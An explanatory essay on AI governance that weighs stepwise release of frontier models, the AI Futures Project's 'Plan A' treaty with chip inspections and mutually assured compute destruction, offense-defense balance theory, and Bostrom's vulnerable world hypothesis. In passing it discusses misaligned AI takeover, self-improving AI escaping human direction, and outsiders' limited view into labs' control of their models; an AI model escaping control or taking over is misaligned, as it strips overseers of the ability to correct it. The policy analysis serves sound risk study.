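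A model that a developer keeps to itself may really be dangerous. If it could show thousands of criminals how to break into hospitals, releasing it on schedule to preserve a balance of power might do more harm than holding it back for six months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are willing to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". A rule that punished every delay would discourage such caution.

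Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain strict regulations that only Anthropic could easily comply with. It also quotes another critic, who said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei suggested Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". This is hearsay, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei said and even weaker evidence of what he intends.

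How a developer uses a withheld model is more informative. If it uses the model to build a stronger one, its lead can grow even if it withheld the model only to keep it from criminals. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A developer worried about its own power could stop using the model, or at least stop using it for AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step in this direction, but the company can then use the model to improve its successors, even if the public still doesn't have it.

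A company could let outside evaluators check what it was doing without releasing the model to everyone. Amodei proposes that developers give such evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has begun working with some, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. An evaluator could find out that a company had a much stronger model than it admitted, or that it was using a supposedly shelved model to train the next one. Governments and rival developers would then have better evidence to act on.

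Evaluators would be less able to predict what a company would do later. A model withheld for safety would be just as powerful if new owners took over the company, or if a government ordered the company to use it against political opponents.

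## Can the upgrades stay small once AI speeds up AI research?

Under stepwise release, every upgrade has to stay small, even while developers use their newest models to build the next ones. This recursive self-improvement makes that harder, because a lead of a few months gives a bigger advantage when AI improves faster.

Suppose a follower's AI is as effective today as the leader's was three months ago. If effectiveness doubles every year, the leader's AI is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as effective as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 2³, or 8, times as effective. A leader with 20% of the world's compute, facing a coalition with half of the rest (40%), needs an AI more than twice as effective as the coalition's to win. A three-month lead provides that advantage if effectiveness doubles every month, but falls far short if it doubles every year.

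A small lead could quickly become a large one. Suppose a developer's AI doubles in effectiveness every year until it is good enough at research, then every month, and the leader reaches that point three months before its rival. At first the leader's AI is 1.19 times as effective as the rival's. Three months later it is 8 times as effective, even though the rival has made no mistakes and is still exactly three months behind.

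| Effectiveness doubles every | Value of a three-month lead | Time between 1.5-fold upgrades | Progress during a month and a half of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 7 months | 1.09 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 10 weeks | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 18 days | 2.8 times |

The last column is a problem even for a developer that wants to follow the plan. If it needs a month and a half to test a model and release it to the public, and continues its research in the meantime, then at monthly doubling the AI in its laboratory will be 2.8 times as effective as the one it releases, which breaks the limit of 2. To stay within the limit, it would have to stop its research while it prepared each release.

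Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier work on leads and hoarded ideas concerned slower progress, but he now makes this argument about fast progress. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that a company six months behind could end up with far less capable AI if its rival automated research. He thought a six-month lead would not let anyone take over the world without an intelligence explosion.

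### How much of the research can AI do?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete without help. This length has grown exponentially for years. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the growth now seems to be getting even faster, as he and his colleagues had predicted in 2025. He added that METR's tests can't show this clearly because they have become too easy for the best models.

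He gives a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, which goes further than Altman and Pachocki's forecast for OpenAI.

The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast. No AI, however capable, could speed it up further without taking over some of that 10%.

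### Could a shortage of compute prevent a runaway?

The best argument against runaway progress is that AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which the researchers spend five thinking and writing code and five waiting for experiments to run. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast cuts the first five weeks to a few hours, but the experiments still take five weeks, so the project goes only about twice as fast. Adding a million more AIs doesn't help if they all have to queue for the same chips, and getting more chips means building factories and power stations, which takes years.

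The shortage could also get worse. If researchers have already found the improvements that show up in small experiments, the remaining ones may appear only in large, expensive training runs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its latest plan estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute.

One reply is that a better AI would waste fewer experiments, because it might predict which ideas will fail or stop a run after an hour instead of a week. It might also find a way to train models with half the compute, which would cut the five weeks of experiments to two and a half and bring the next discovery sooner. The shortage of compute stops a runaway only if efficiency improvements get harder to find fast enough to cancel this gain, and nobody has shown that they do.

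A shortage of compute could still make a large difference by slowing progress. At one doubling every four months, a three-month lead amounts to a factor of about 1.7, which is just within the limit of 2. Kokotajlo points out that slower progress would also be easier to govern. If AI can improve quickly only in enormous data centres, governments can control its progress by watching them. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could probably do it in a few months, and the present situation would be even more dangerous than it looks.

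### Does Zuckerberg's answer solve the problem?

Zuckerberg accepts that an AI able to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same power supply could overturn his balance of power. But he adds in his essay for Meta that a lab will fall behind unless it lets its AI use substantial compute to improve itself.

He considers that several labs might reach this stage at about the same time and that their AIs might keep one another in check. He doesn't want to depend on this, because he sees no way to be sure that an AI not directed by people would be benevolent. He proposes instead to keep most compute for people's own goals. This depends on Meta, the other frontier labs and the cloud companies building so much compute that they can stay competitive at self-improvement with the remainder.

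This answer sets a share of the hardware, but the problem he describes is how much intelligence each unit of hardware produces. If people's agents have 90% of the compute and the self-improving AI has 10%, the agents come out ahead only while that AI is less than nine times as effective per unit of compute. If its effectiveness doubles every year, the agents can be about three years behind and still come out ahead, but if it doubles every month, they can be only about three months behind, even if every person and company with compute joins the same side.

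The answer could therefore work if labs passed on each improvement almost at once. Zuckerberg wants labs to release their models, and he says rivals copy innovations within months. But when AI doubles in effectiveness every month, a rival that takes three months to copy an innovation has AI only an eighth as effective as the leader's.

The division of compute is also easy to undo, because the same companies would own both parts. Zuckerberg says that if such an AI showed any sign of harmful behaviour, the labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately". He doesn't say how they would do this while competing in a market where he considers a two-month advantage incredibly valuable.

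Kokotajlo has suggested requiring a similar division by law. Leading companies now use perhaps half of their compute for research and training. He would require them to use 80% for serving customers and no more than 20% for research. Inspectors could check this split without understanding the research. He guessed that the rule would slow AI progress by 25–50%. If AI capabilities would otherwise double every month, halving the speed of progress would cut the value of a three-month lead from 8 times to about 2.8, which is still over the limit of 2.

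### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed scheme for keeping progress slow and shared is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project, the American non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026. *AI 2027* is a forecast of disaster that Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group called Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its announcement.

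Plan A is a year-by-year story. In 2029, with AI about to automate its own research, the US president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises what follows. The two countries pause all new training while they declare their chips and inspect each other's data centres. Most other countries join them in a body called the Consortium. Training restarts in 2030, and AI matches the top human experts in every field by 2035. The Consortium then stops making it more capable until 2040 to give researchers time to solve alignment. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in about 2030.

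The Consortium works on four principles:

- It buys time by forbidding rapid, automated AI research and slowing down whenever it isn't confident that the next step is safe.
- It makes nearly all AI research public, though people's conversations with AI stay private.
- It spreads AI broadly, so that dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- It keeps progress reversible by relying on bigger data centres more than on cleverer algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm.

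*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, describes a proposal close to stepwise release. Under the plan, the United States and China raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies train models up to the ceiling and make them available to everyone in the world. No developer gets far ahead, because the ceiling also applies to the models it uses internally.

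Until there is a treaty, Plan A recommends smaller measures, including a limit on the internal–public gap. The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan but welcomes this limit as a way to help outsiders understand AI and share in its benefits. However, the post also quotes a line from the scenario under which the AIs that the Consortium releases to the public "should be bad at AI research". The public would then have weaker AI in the one field where a lead can grow by itself. The transparency rules are supposed to make up for this by letting outsiders watch the research and take part in it.

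### What would research transparency change?

An essay in Planned Obsolescence by a METR researcher explains how little outsiders can now see inside AI companies. For a recent report on the risk that these companies will lose control of their models, METR had to send them a list of questions and justify each one in advance, so it could not ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they wanted. When METR placed an employee inside one company to test its defences, he had to hide his progress from his own manager for three weeks.

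Under Plan A, anyone could see almost everything that a company's researchers see and run any experiment they can run. The main exceptions would be customers' data and the models' weights, which even the researchers could not copy. If a company began training a model above the ceiling, its competitors would notice and have a strong reason to complain.

This would remove much of the uncertainty that weakens the threat behind stepwise release. Nobody would need a leak to learn that a stronger model existed, and a developer could not pretend that a successful training run had failed. It would also be much harder to train an AI to serve its maker in secret. The METR researcher admits that the drawbacks are very serious, since the world's most valuable companies would lose their trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Kokotajlo thinks total transparency is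 probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

### How would the two countries check each other?

Plan A assumes that the United States and China will cheat if they can, so it relies on controlling chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to licensed data centres and trace existing chips through sales records. Alexander cites the plan's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that secretly used the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

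Kokotajlo says his team tested whether a secret project could overtake the public ones by working out how the Chinese government might hide one under a hydroelectric dam, including how it would smuggle in and power the chips. They concluded that the hidden project would be too slow to do so within a few years. The monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

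If one side broke the deal openly, the other could destroy its new data centres. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Both sides would agree to it and prepare for it in advance, unlike Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage one another's projects without permission. Each country's new chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending them a code. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's army, and China would build its own in Canada. Attacking a data centre in either place would be less likely to start a world war than a missile strike near Washington.

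### How likely do the authors think it is to work?

Hamamoto reports estimates from a supplement to Plan A that compares the plan with other strategies. Lifland estimated how well each strategy would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029, and five of the authors estimated how likely each strategy was to happen.

| Strategy | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
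|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China's AI projects and use the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Slow American developers through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| The leading lab spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

80,000 Hours puts the chance of Plan A "or something like it" happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15%. Lifland's 72% leaves a 28% chance of a takeover, but his estimate is for a government attempting the plan, and the attempt could fail. Lifland says he is not confident in the exact numbers. The estimates are useful mainly for showing that people who spent a year on the plan consider it unlikely to happen and dangerous even if it does.

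The team also ran about ten role-playing exercises that began with the two governments wanting a deal like Plan A. These went better on average than the exercises that began with a race. In one, however, researchers solved alignment, but the US president still became a dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world. The exercise illustrates how a deal between two governments could keep everyone else out of the balance of power, though it can't show how likely that is.

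### Would more compute make a breakdown worse?

Plan A holds back algorithms but lets countries keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. By the plan's own figures, the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. At that rate, a process that would have taken a year with 2030's compute would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

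A large speedup in AI research would make even small leads very valuable. If AI would otherwise double in effectiveness every month, a 25-fold speedup would make it double about every 29 hours, and a developer with a one-week head start would have AI more than 50 times as effective as its rivals'.

The objection is especially serious for anyone who thinks a shortage of compute would prevent a runaway. If they are right, the world is fairly safe now, and Plan A would remove the shortage that protects it.

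Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to prevent this, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry it out. Suppose the United States broke the deal and China found out. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would lose its own. The two countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, because otherwise the United States could soon rebuild. China would suffer this loss for certain to prevent something that might not happen. Hesitating for even a few days could make its response too late, and it might already be too late if the Americans had copied their new model elsewhere.

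Kokotajlo replies that the attacker's own losses are intentional. A country that could destroy its rival's computers without losing much itself might do it over a trade dispute. He expects governments to accept the losses if they believe a rival is about to gain complete power over them. If they think a new project is probably safe, they may let it go ahead and hope for the best. He admits this is possible but considers it better than an unregulated race.

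Forethought suggests that AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically after a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could ruin both economies before anyone had time to stop the bombing.

Its main alternative is to ban new data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. A breakdown would then be less explosive, because building more compute takes time. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with this version too, though he sees two disadvantages. Governments can't undo a discovery, and safer kinds of AI may need much more compute. An AI that reasons in readable English, for example, might need ten times as much as one whose reasoning nobody can follow.

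The choice also affects which countries could resist others. Forethought puts the shares of compute before the deal at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. With those shares, all the other countries together could not match the United States even if their AI were three times as effective. By 2040 under Plan A, the shares would be 35%, 20% and 45%, and the United States would need AI almost 1.9 times as effective as everyone else's to win. Either a ban on new data centres or mutual destruction would preserve America's dominance, because each country would have roughly the computers it had before the deal.

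Forethought, however, sees a stronger China as a drawback. If the deal failed and the race resumed, China would be more likely to win, and Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator.

### Who would decide what is too dangerous?

Plan A explains in detail how countries would observe and threaten one another, but says much less about how they would settle disputes. In one scene, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can learn while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the purpose of a treaty is to replace such contests with rules. Governments might refuse to put their economies at a rival's mercy if they don't know what steps would come before the rival used that power.

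The post's writer adds in the comments that nuclear deterrence relies on radar, which clearly shows whether missiles are coming, whereas the only warning of runaway AI might be a disagreement among experts. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might also trigger the destruction just to get ahead.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thought that openness and the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement on the present even without one. That may be true, but the lack of a better procedure matters for stepwise release, because regulators would have to decide before every upgrade whether it was small enough. If they decided by bargaining, the limit would be set by the strongest countries, which it is supposed to restrain.

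The post also argues that China might not want the deal. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and lists industries where China leads, from batteries to industrial robots. A confident China might not believe that eight months could decide its future. Plan A's author answered that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States would become keener to make one.

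Privacy is the objection that most directly affects ordinary people. The plan would ban new advanced open-weight models and run nearly all AI in data centres that governments can physically monitor. Companies would promise not to keep records of some conversations, but only for weaker AIs, and according to the post, nothing in the plan would force governments to respect that promise. An opposition party that used AI to plan its campaign would have to trust the government it was trying to defeat. The author replied that the plan would still work without the ban and with much more private use, and that every alternative except a complete halt would be worse for privacy.

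A commenter on the post argued more generally that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan that gives the power to the people carrying it out, and that they will prefer the second one. Plan A's defence against this is that the public could see what was happening. But seeing an abuse doesn't stop it, and people who had only monitored AI would have few means of resisting.

### Could small groups use the published methods?

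Publishing research helps honest developers catch up, but it helps everyone else too. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement expects that researchers will eventually discover and publish a method so efficient that modest hardware is enough for superhuman AI. Inspecting giant data centres would then be useless. The commenter suggests treating AI research like nuclear weapons research, with security clearances and criminal penalties for sharing it.

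Kokotajlo answered that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe, though he was open to stricter rules if politicians supported them. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem for long. If inspectors from both countries worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn the efficient method, and either could use it in secret.

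The plan tries to prevent the discovery instead of hiding it. The Consortium would discourage new algorithms and get most of its progress from larger training runs, which small groups can't copy. Alexander accepts that this works only for a while. Once a dangerous AI can run on an ordinary university's equipment, no treaty based on counting chips can hold. He thinks the world should finish its work on alignment before then, within a few decades.

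Stepwise release is difficult in general because keeping leads small requires sharing methods, or at least the models they produce, and the more widely a developer shares its methods, the fewer resources anyone needs to build something dangerous.

### Does a close race leave time for caution?

Nick Bostrom identified another drawback of sharing in his 2017 paper on openness. If developers publish their methods and code, their rivals stay close behind. This makes it less likely that one group will control advanced AI, but it also means that any developer that slows down risks being overtaken. A developer with a one-year lead could spend six months testing a model and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead would have to choose between testing the model properly and winning. Bostrom still thought that sharing safety methods was probably good.

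A balance of power therefore creates the conditions for a reckless race, unless something makes all the developers slow down together. Plan A addresses this with its common ceiling. A company that spends six months on testing loses nothing if its rivals have to wait too. Publishing every discovery also makes racing less rewarding, because a company that takes a risk to find a better algorithm has to share it with its competitors. Zuckerberg's plan would keep several labs close together without such a ceiling, leaving each afraid to pause.

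### Is stepwise release easier than a pause?

Michael Dickens concedes that stepwise release would need much the same treaty and enforcement as a pause. Plan A supports his point, because it was written by six people who wanted AI to keep advancing, yet it calls for inspectors in every large data centre and a remote switch held by each country's main rival.

In some respects a pause would be simpler to enforce than stepwise release. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody was training a new frontier model. Under stepwise release they would have to tell a permitted upgrade from one slightly too large, before training had finished and without a reliable way to measure an upgrade's size. They would also have to make sure that developers released what they built.

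A pause does not have to prevent wide distribution either. If the leaders stopped, the companies now a few months behind could continue until they caught up. Developers could release the models they were already using internally, if these were safe enough, and the first round of stepwise release would begin with everyone roughly equal.

Kokotajlo objects to a long pause mainly because it would probably not last. Alexander points to arms control, where the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades but expired in 2026, and the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If a pause ended after ten years with alignment still unsolved, the race would start again. Kokotajlo would rather use the time to build AI that is good enough to help with alignment but not strong enough to escape control. He also thinks moving forward slowly helps the public projects stay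 ahead of any secret ones.

These are reasons to resume progress at some point, but they don't make stepwise release easier to enforce. Kokotajlo says a complete halt might do even better than Plan A at preventing a concentration of power, and he might support one if he became convinced that countries could keep to it for decades. He has also changed his mind about where to begin, and now thinks the United States should restrain its own companies before asking China for a deal, partly because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing the American companies would slow them too.

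## Why might wide access favour attackers over defenders?

People would not necessarily be safe even if everyone had equally good AI. Two enemies with identical rifles can still kill each other, and the one who shoots first will probably win. They would have much less to fear if they had identical fortresses instead. Wide distribution therefore protects people only if AI helps defenders more than attackers.

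### When can rivals live in peace?

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why states that only want to keep what they have still get into arms races and wars. States often can't protect themselves without endangering others, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anybody, but Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts.

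The security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, both sides can feel secure with similar forces, and weak states can hold off strong ones. When attack is easier, each side has a reason to strike first, even if neither wants to take anything from the other.

Governments' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence also matter. Before 1914, European leaders expected the next war to be short, with light losses for whoever moved first, so they rushed to mobilise. But in the war, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

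It also helps if rivals can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. A fortress can't invade anyone, so a state that builds only fortresses shows that it has no plans to. But many weapons are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Combining the two factors gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
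|---|---|---|
| **Weapons for attack and defence look the same** | Very dangerous, because even peaceful states behave like aggressors | Rivals worry one another, but all can be fairly secure |
| **Weapons for attack and defence look different** | Aggression is possible, but preparations for it give warning | Very safe |

An AI that finds software flaws is hard to classify as a weapon for attack or defence, because a bank can use it to repair flaws in its systems and a thief can use the same model to break in. Having such an AI reveals little about someone's intentions, so everyone's safety depends heavily on whether defence is easier than attack.

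*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges part of the standard theory. In its model of two states, a strong advantage for defence is still best, but the worst case is a moderate advantage for attack. States then pay for large armies to deter each other, and the wars that break out are large. If attack has a very strong advantage, wars are more likely but also quicker and cheaper. Even a quick and cheap war, however, could concentrate power by leaving the winner in charge of everything.

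### What happens as both sides get stronger?

Giving everyone better AI would strengthen both attackers and defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. They found that attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later.

One of their models describes an invasion, illustrated here with example numbers. A border has ten crossing points, each with room for 1,000 soldiers from each side. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its army at a few points.

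| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each crossing | Crossings attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies grow from 1,000 to 2,000 soldiers, the attacker can overwhelm two thinly defended crossings instead of one. But once the defender has 500 soldiers at every crossing, no weak points remain.

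Garfinkel and Dafoe see something similar in Germany's invasion of France in 1940. France had not extended its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been able to close it.

Their other main model is about software flaws. If a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *a* of them at random and the defender finds and fixes *d* of them at random, the number the attacker can still use is on average:

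*a* · (1 − *d*/*N*)

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can use about 9 of them, because the defender has probably fixed only one of those 10. If each side finds 50, the attacker can use about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker can use none.

An AI that makes everyone somewhat better at finding software flaws could make software less safe, while a much better AI could make it safer than it is today. Releasing AI in steps might mean passing slowly through the dangerous middle stage.

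Attackers and defenders who use the same AI will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this would help defenders. But their model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that AI coding assistants can introduce flaws into widely used applications. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders can fix them, defenders may never reach the stage where better AI helps them more than it helps attackers.

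### When does the pattern fail?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern appears if the attacker can at first exploit gaps in the defence, the defender can eventually do everything possible to close each gap, and these efforts succeed. Closing every gap must also be enough to defeat the whole attack.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If *A* missiles attack a ship, the ship fires *D* interceptors, and each interceptor has a probability *P* of destroying its target, the expected number of missiles that get through is:

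*A* · (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If a ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of working, 4% of the missiles get through. That is 4 out of 100, or 40 out of 1,000, so the ship is in more danger when both sides have ten times as many weapons, even though it still has two interceptors for each missile. Interceptors packed tightly enough to form a solid wall would get in one another's way and might hit the ship.

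Garfinkel and Dafoe are less certain about swarms of armed drones. Defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might cover every approach. Bigger swarms would probably help attackers at first, but nobody knows whether they would eventually help defenders.

Defenders could not easily vaccinate people against every pathogen an attacker might create, because a vaccine usually protects only against particular diseases. Better indoor air filters would protect against many airborne diseases at once, but only in buildings that had them.

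### Why might people with the same AI be less safe?

Access to AI only helps defenders who use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, points out that attackers gain the advantage if they invest and defenders don't. A small hospital might have access to an excellent AI, but have staff who are too busy treating patients to check the hospital's computers with it, whereas anyone attacking the hospital has chosen to spend time on the attack.

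Defenders also have more to protect. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 99% chance of repelling an attack, an attacker who tries all of them has more than a 99.9% chance of getting into at least one. This may be tolerable if the damage stays in one hospital, but it isn't if one successful attack can start a pandemic.

Repairs take time, too. If attackers and defenders each find 90 of the 100 flaws in a system but the defenders have repaired only half of theirs, the attackers can use about 50 flaws, instead of the 9 they could use if the defenders had repaired every flaw they found. A hospital can't switch off its intensive care monitors every time a supplier offers an update, and it has to check that the update won't break anything.

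Attackers can tolerate more AI failures than defenders can. An attacker can run an unreliable AI a hundred times and need only one success, but a power company can't let an unreliable AI rewrite its control software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, which makes it hard for defenders to adopt them where reliability is essential.

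These disadvantages don't always decide the outcome. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes hacking contests between AI agents. There was no significant difference between the agents' success at attack and at defence when a successful defence meant both keeping attackers out and keeping services running. But real defenders also have to deal with old equipment, small budgets and colleagues who click on malicious links.

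Some damage is permanent. A bank can refund a stolen payment and a company can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again or revive people killed by a disease. Society has usually learned to control new dangers by seeing what goes wrong and preventing it next time, which doesn't work if the first disaster is too large.

The threat of retaliation doesn't deter everyone. Jervis observed that mutual assured destruction can keep the peace between nuclear powers almost as well as a strong defence. It works between governments that want to survive and can usually tell who attacked them. It would not work on someone who expects to die in the attack, or who releases a virus that nobody can trace. Other people's AI could help them survive such an attack, but it could not deter the attacker.

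### What advantages do defenders have?

Most people don't want to destroy anything, so defenders usually have more money, skilled workers and compute. If attackers find 10 of a system's 100 flaws while defenders find and fix 90, the attackers have about one flaw left to exploit. Defenders may also cooperate more easily. Jervis noted that a single dominant country has waged most major campaigns of conquest, whereas alliances of equals usually defend the status quo, because allies who set out to conquer expect to quarrel over the gains.

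Defender-first access gives the people who protect systems a new model before the public gets it, so they have time to make repairs. If a bank can fix 90 flaws before any criminal gets the model, most of what the criminal later finds will be useless. But the bank has to finish the repairs during its head start, and for that period it has better AI than the public.

Attackers often have to succeed at several steps, such as getting into a network, finding the right computer and copying its files. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that each step gives defenders another chance to detect the attack. If an attack has five steps and defenders have a 30% chance of noticing each one, about 17% of such attacks will go undetected.

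An attacker who could try ten times would still have an 84% chance of getting through at least once. Police can prevent this by arresting the attacker after the first failure, and a company that hosts an AI can close the attacker's account. Law enforcement is therefore useful even against people whom the threat of prison doesn't deter, as long as their first attempts fail. It is less useful against attackers in countries that protect them.

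### How does the number of users affect the risk?

Even a very small chance that any one person will cause a catastrophe can add up to a large risk if enough people have the means. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gave a simple formula for this. If *E* people can each end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* per year of doing so, the chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is:

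(1 − *P*)^(*E* · *y*)

Sotos estimated that up to 180,000 people wrote at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He used this as a rough guide to how many people could exploit a devastating genetic technique if somebody discovered one. If each of them had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its chance of surviving would fall to 50% after about 39 years.

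The same formula can illustrate the risk of giving many people a dangerous AI. Assume that 100 million people use it and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of trying to cause a catastrophe that would succeed unless somebody stopped it. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

| Attempts that defenders stop | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 63% |
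| 9 out of 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99 out of 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Stopping nine in ten attempted attacks greatly reduces the risk, but that benefit would disappear if the number of users rose to a billion and the new users were as dangerous as the old ones. Defence has to improve as access spreads just to keep the risk the same.

The one-in-a-billion figure is an assumption, and nobody knows the real one. The result doesn't depend on every user being slightly dangerous. It would be almost the same if ten users each had a 1% chance per year of making such an attempt and the other 99,999,990 were harmless.

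The formula assumes that people act independently and that the danger stays constant, but one attack could inspire others, or a new vaccine could make a whole class of attacks harmless. The formula also counts only the harm users might do. Some of the 100 million would use the same AI to develop vaccines or repair software, and the 9-in-10 figure has to include the effects of their work.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

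Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful, or a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. This is partly why they were not what Nick Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks many cities would then have been destroyed by people who were acting out of hatred, trying to extort money or just curious to see what would happen. Governments could have tried to ban nuclear physics or confiscate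 all the glass, but the secret would have got out, and people would have hidden what they needed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate on the most important problems. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

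He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What causes the devastation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Many people each have a reason to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
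| 0 | A technology has a disastrous effect that nobody expected | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Wide distribution is most dangerous if there is a Type 1 vulnerability, meaning a technology that makes mass destruction easy, because it could give millions of people the means to exploit it. A balance of power is meant to reduce Type 2a dangers, in which powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction, by ensuring that no attacker escapes the consequences. But if striking first has a large advantage, as in Jervis's most dangerous world, even equally strong rivals might attack each other out of fear.

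A technology can create a Type 1 vulnerability without being very easy to use. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that could kill billions and that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. He thinks such a pathogen would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, since groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, have tried to get biological weapons. A small nuclear bomb that took the same effort to make might not destroy civilisation, because most cities would probably survive.

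### How convincing is the hypothesis?

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

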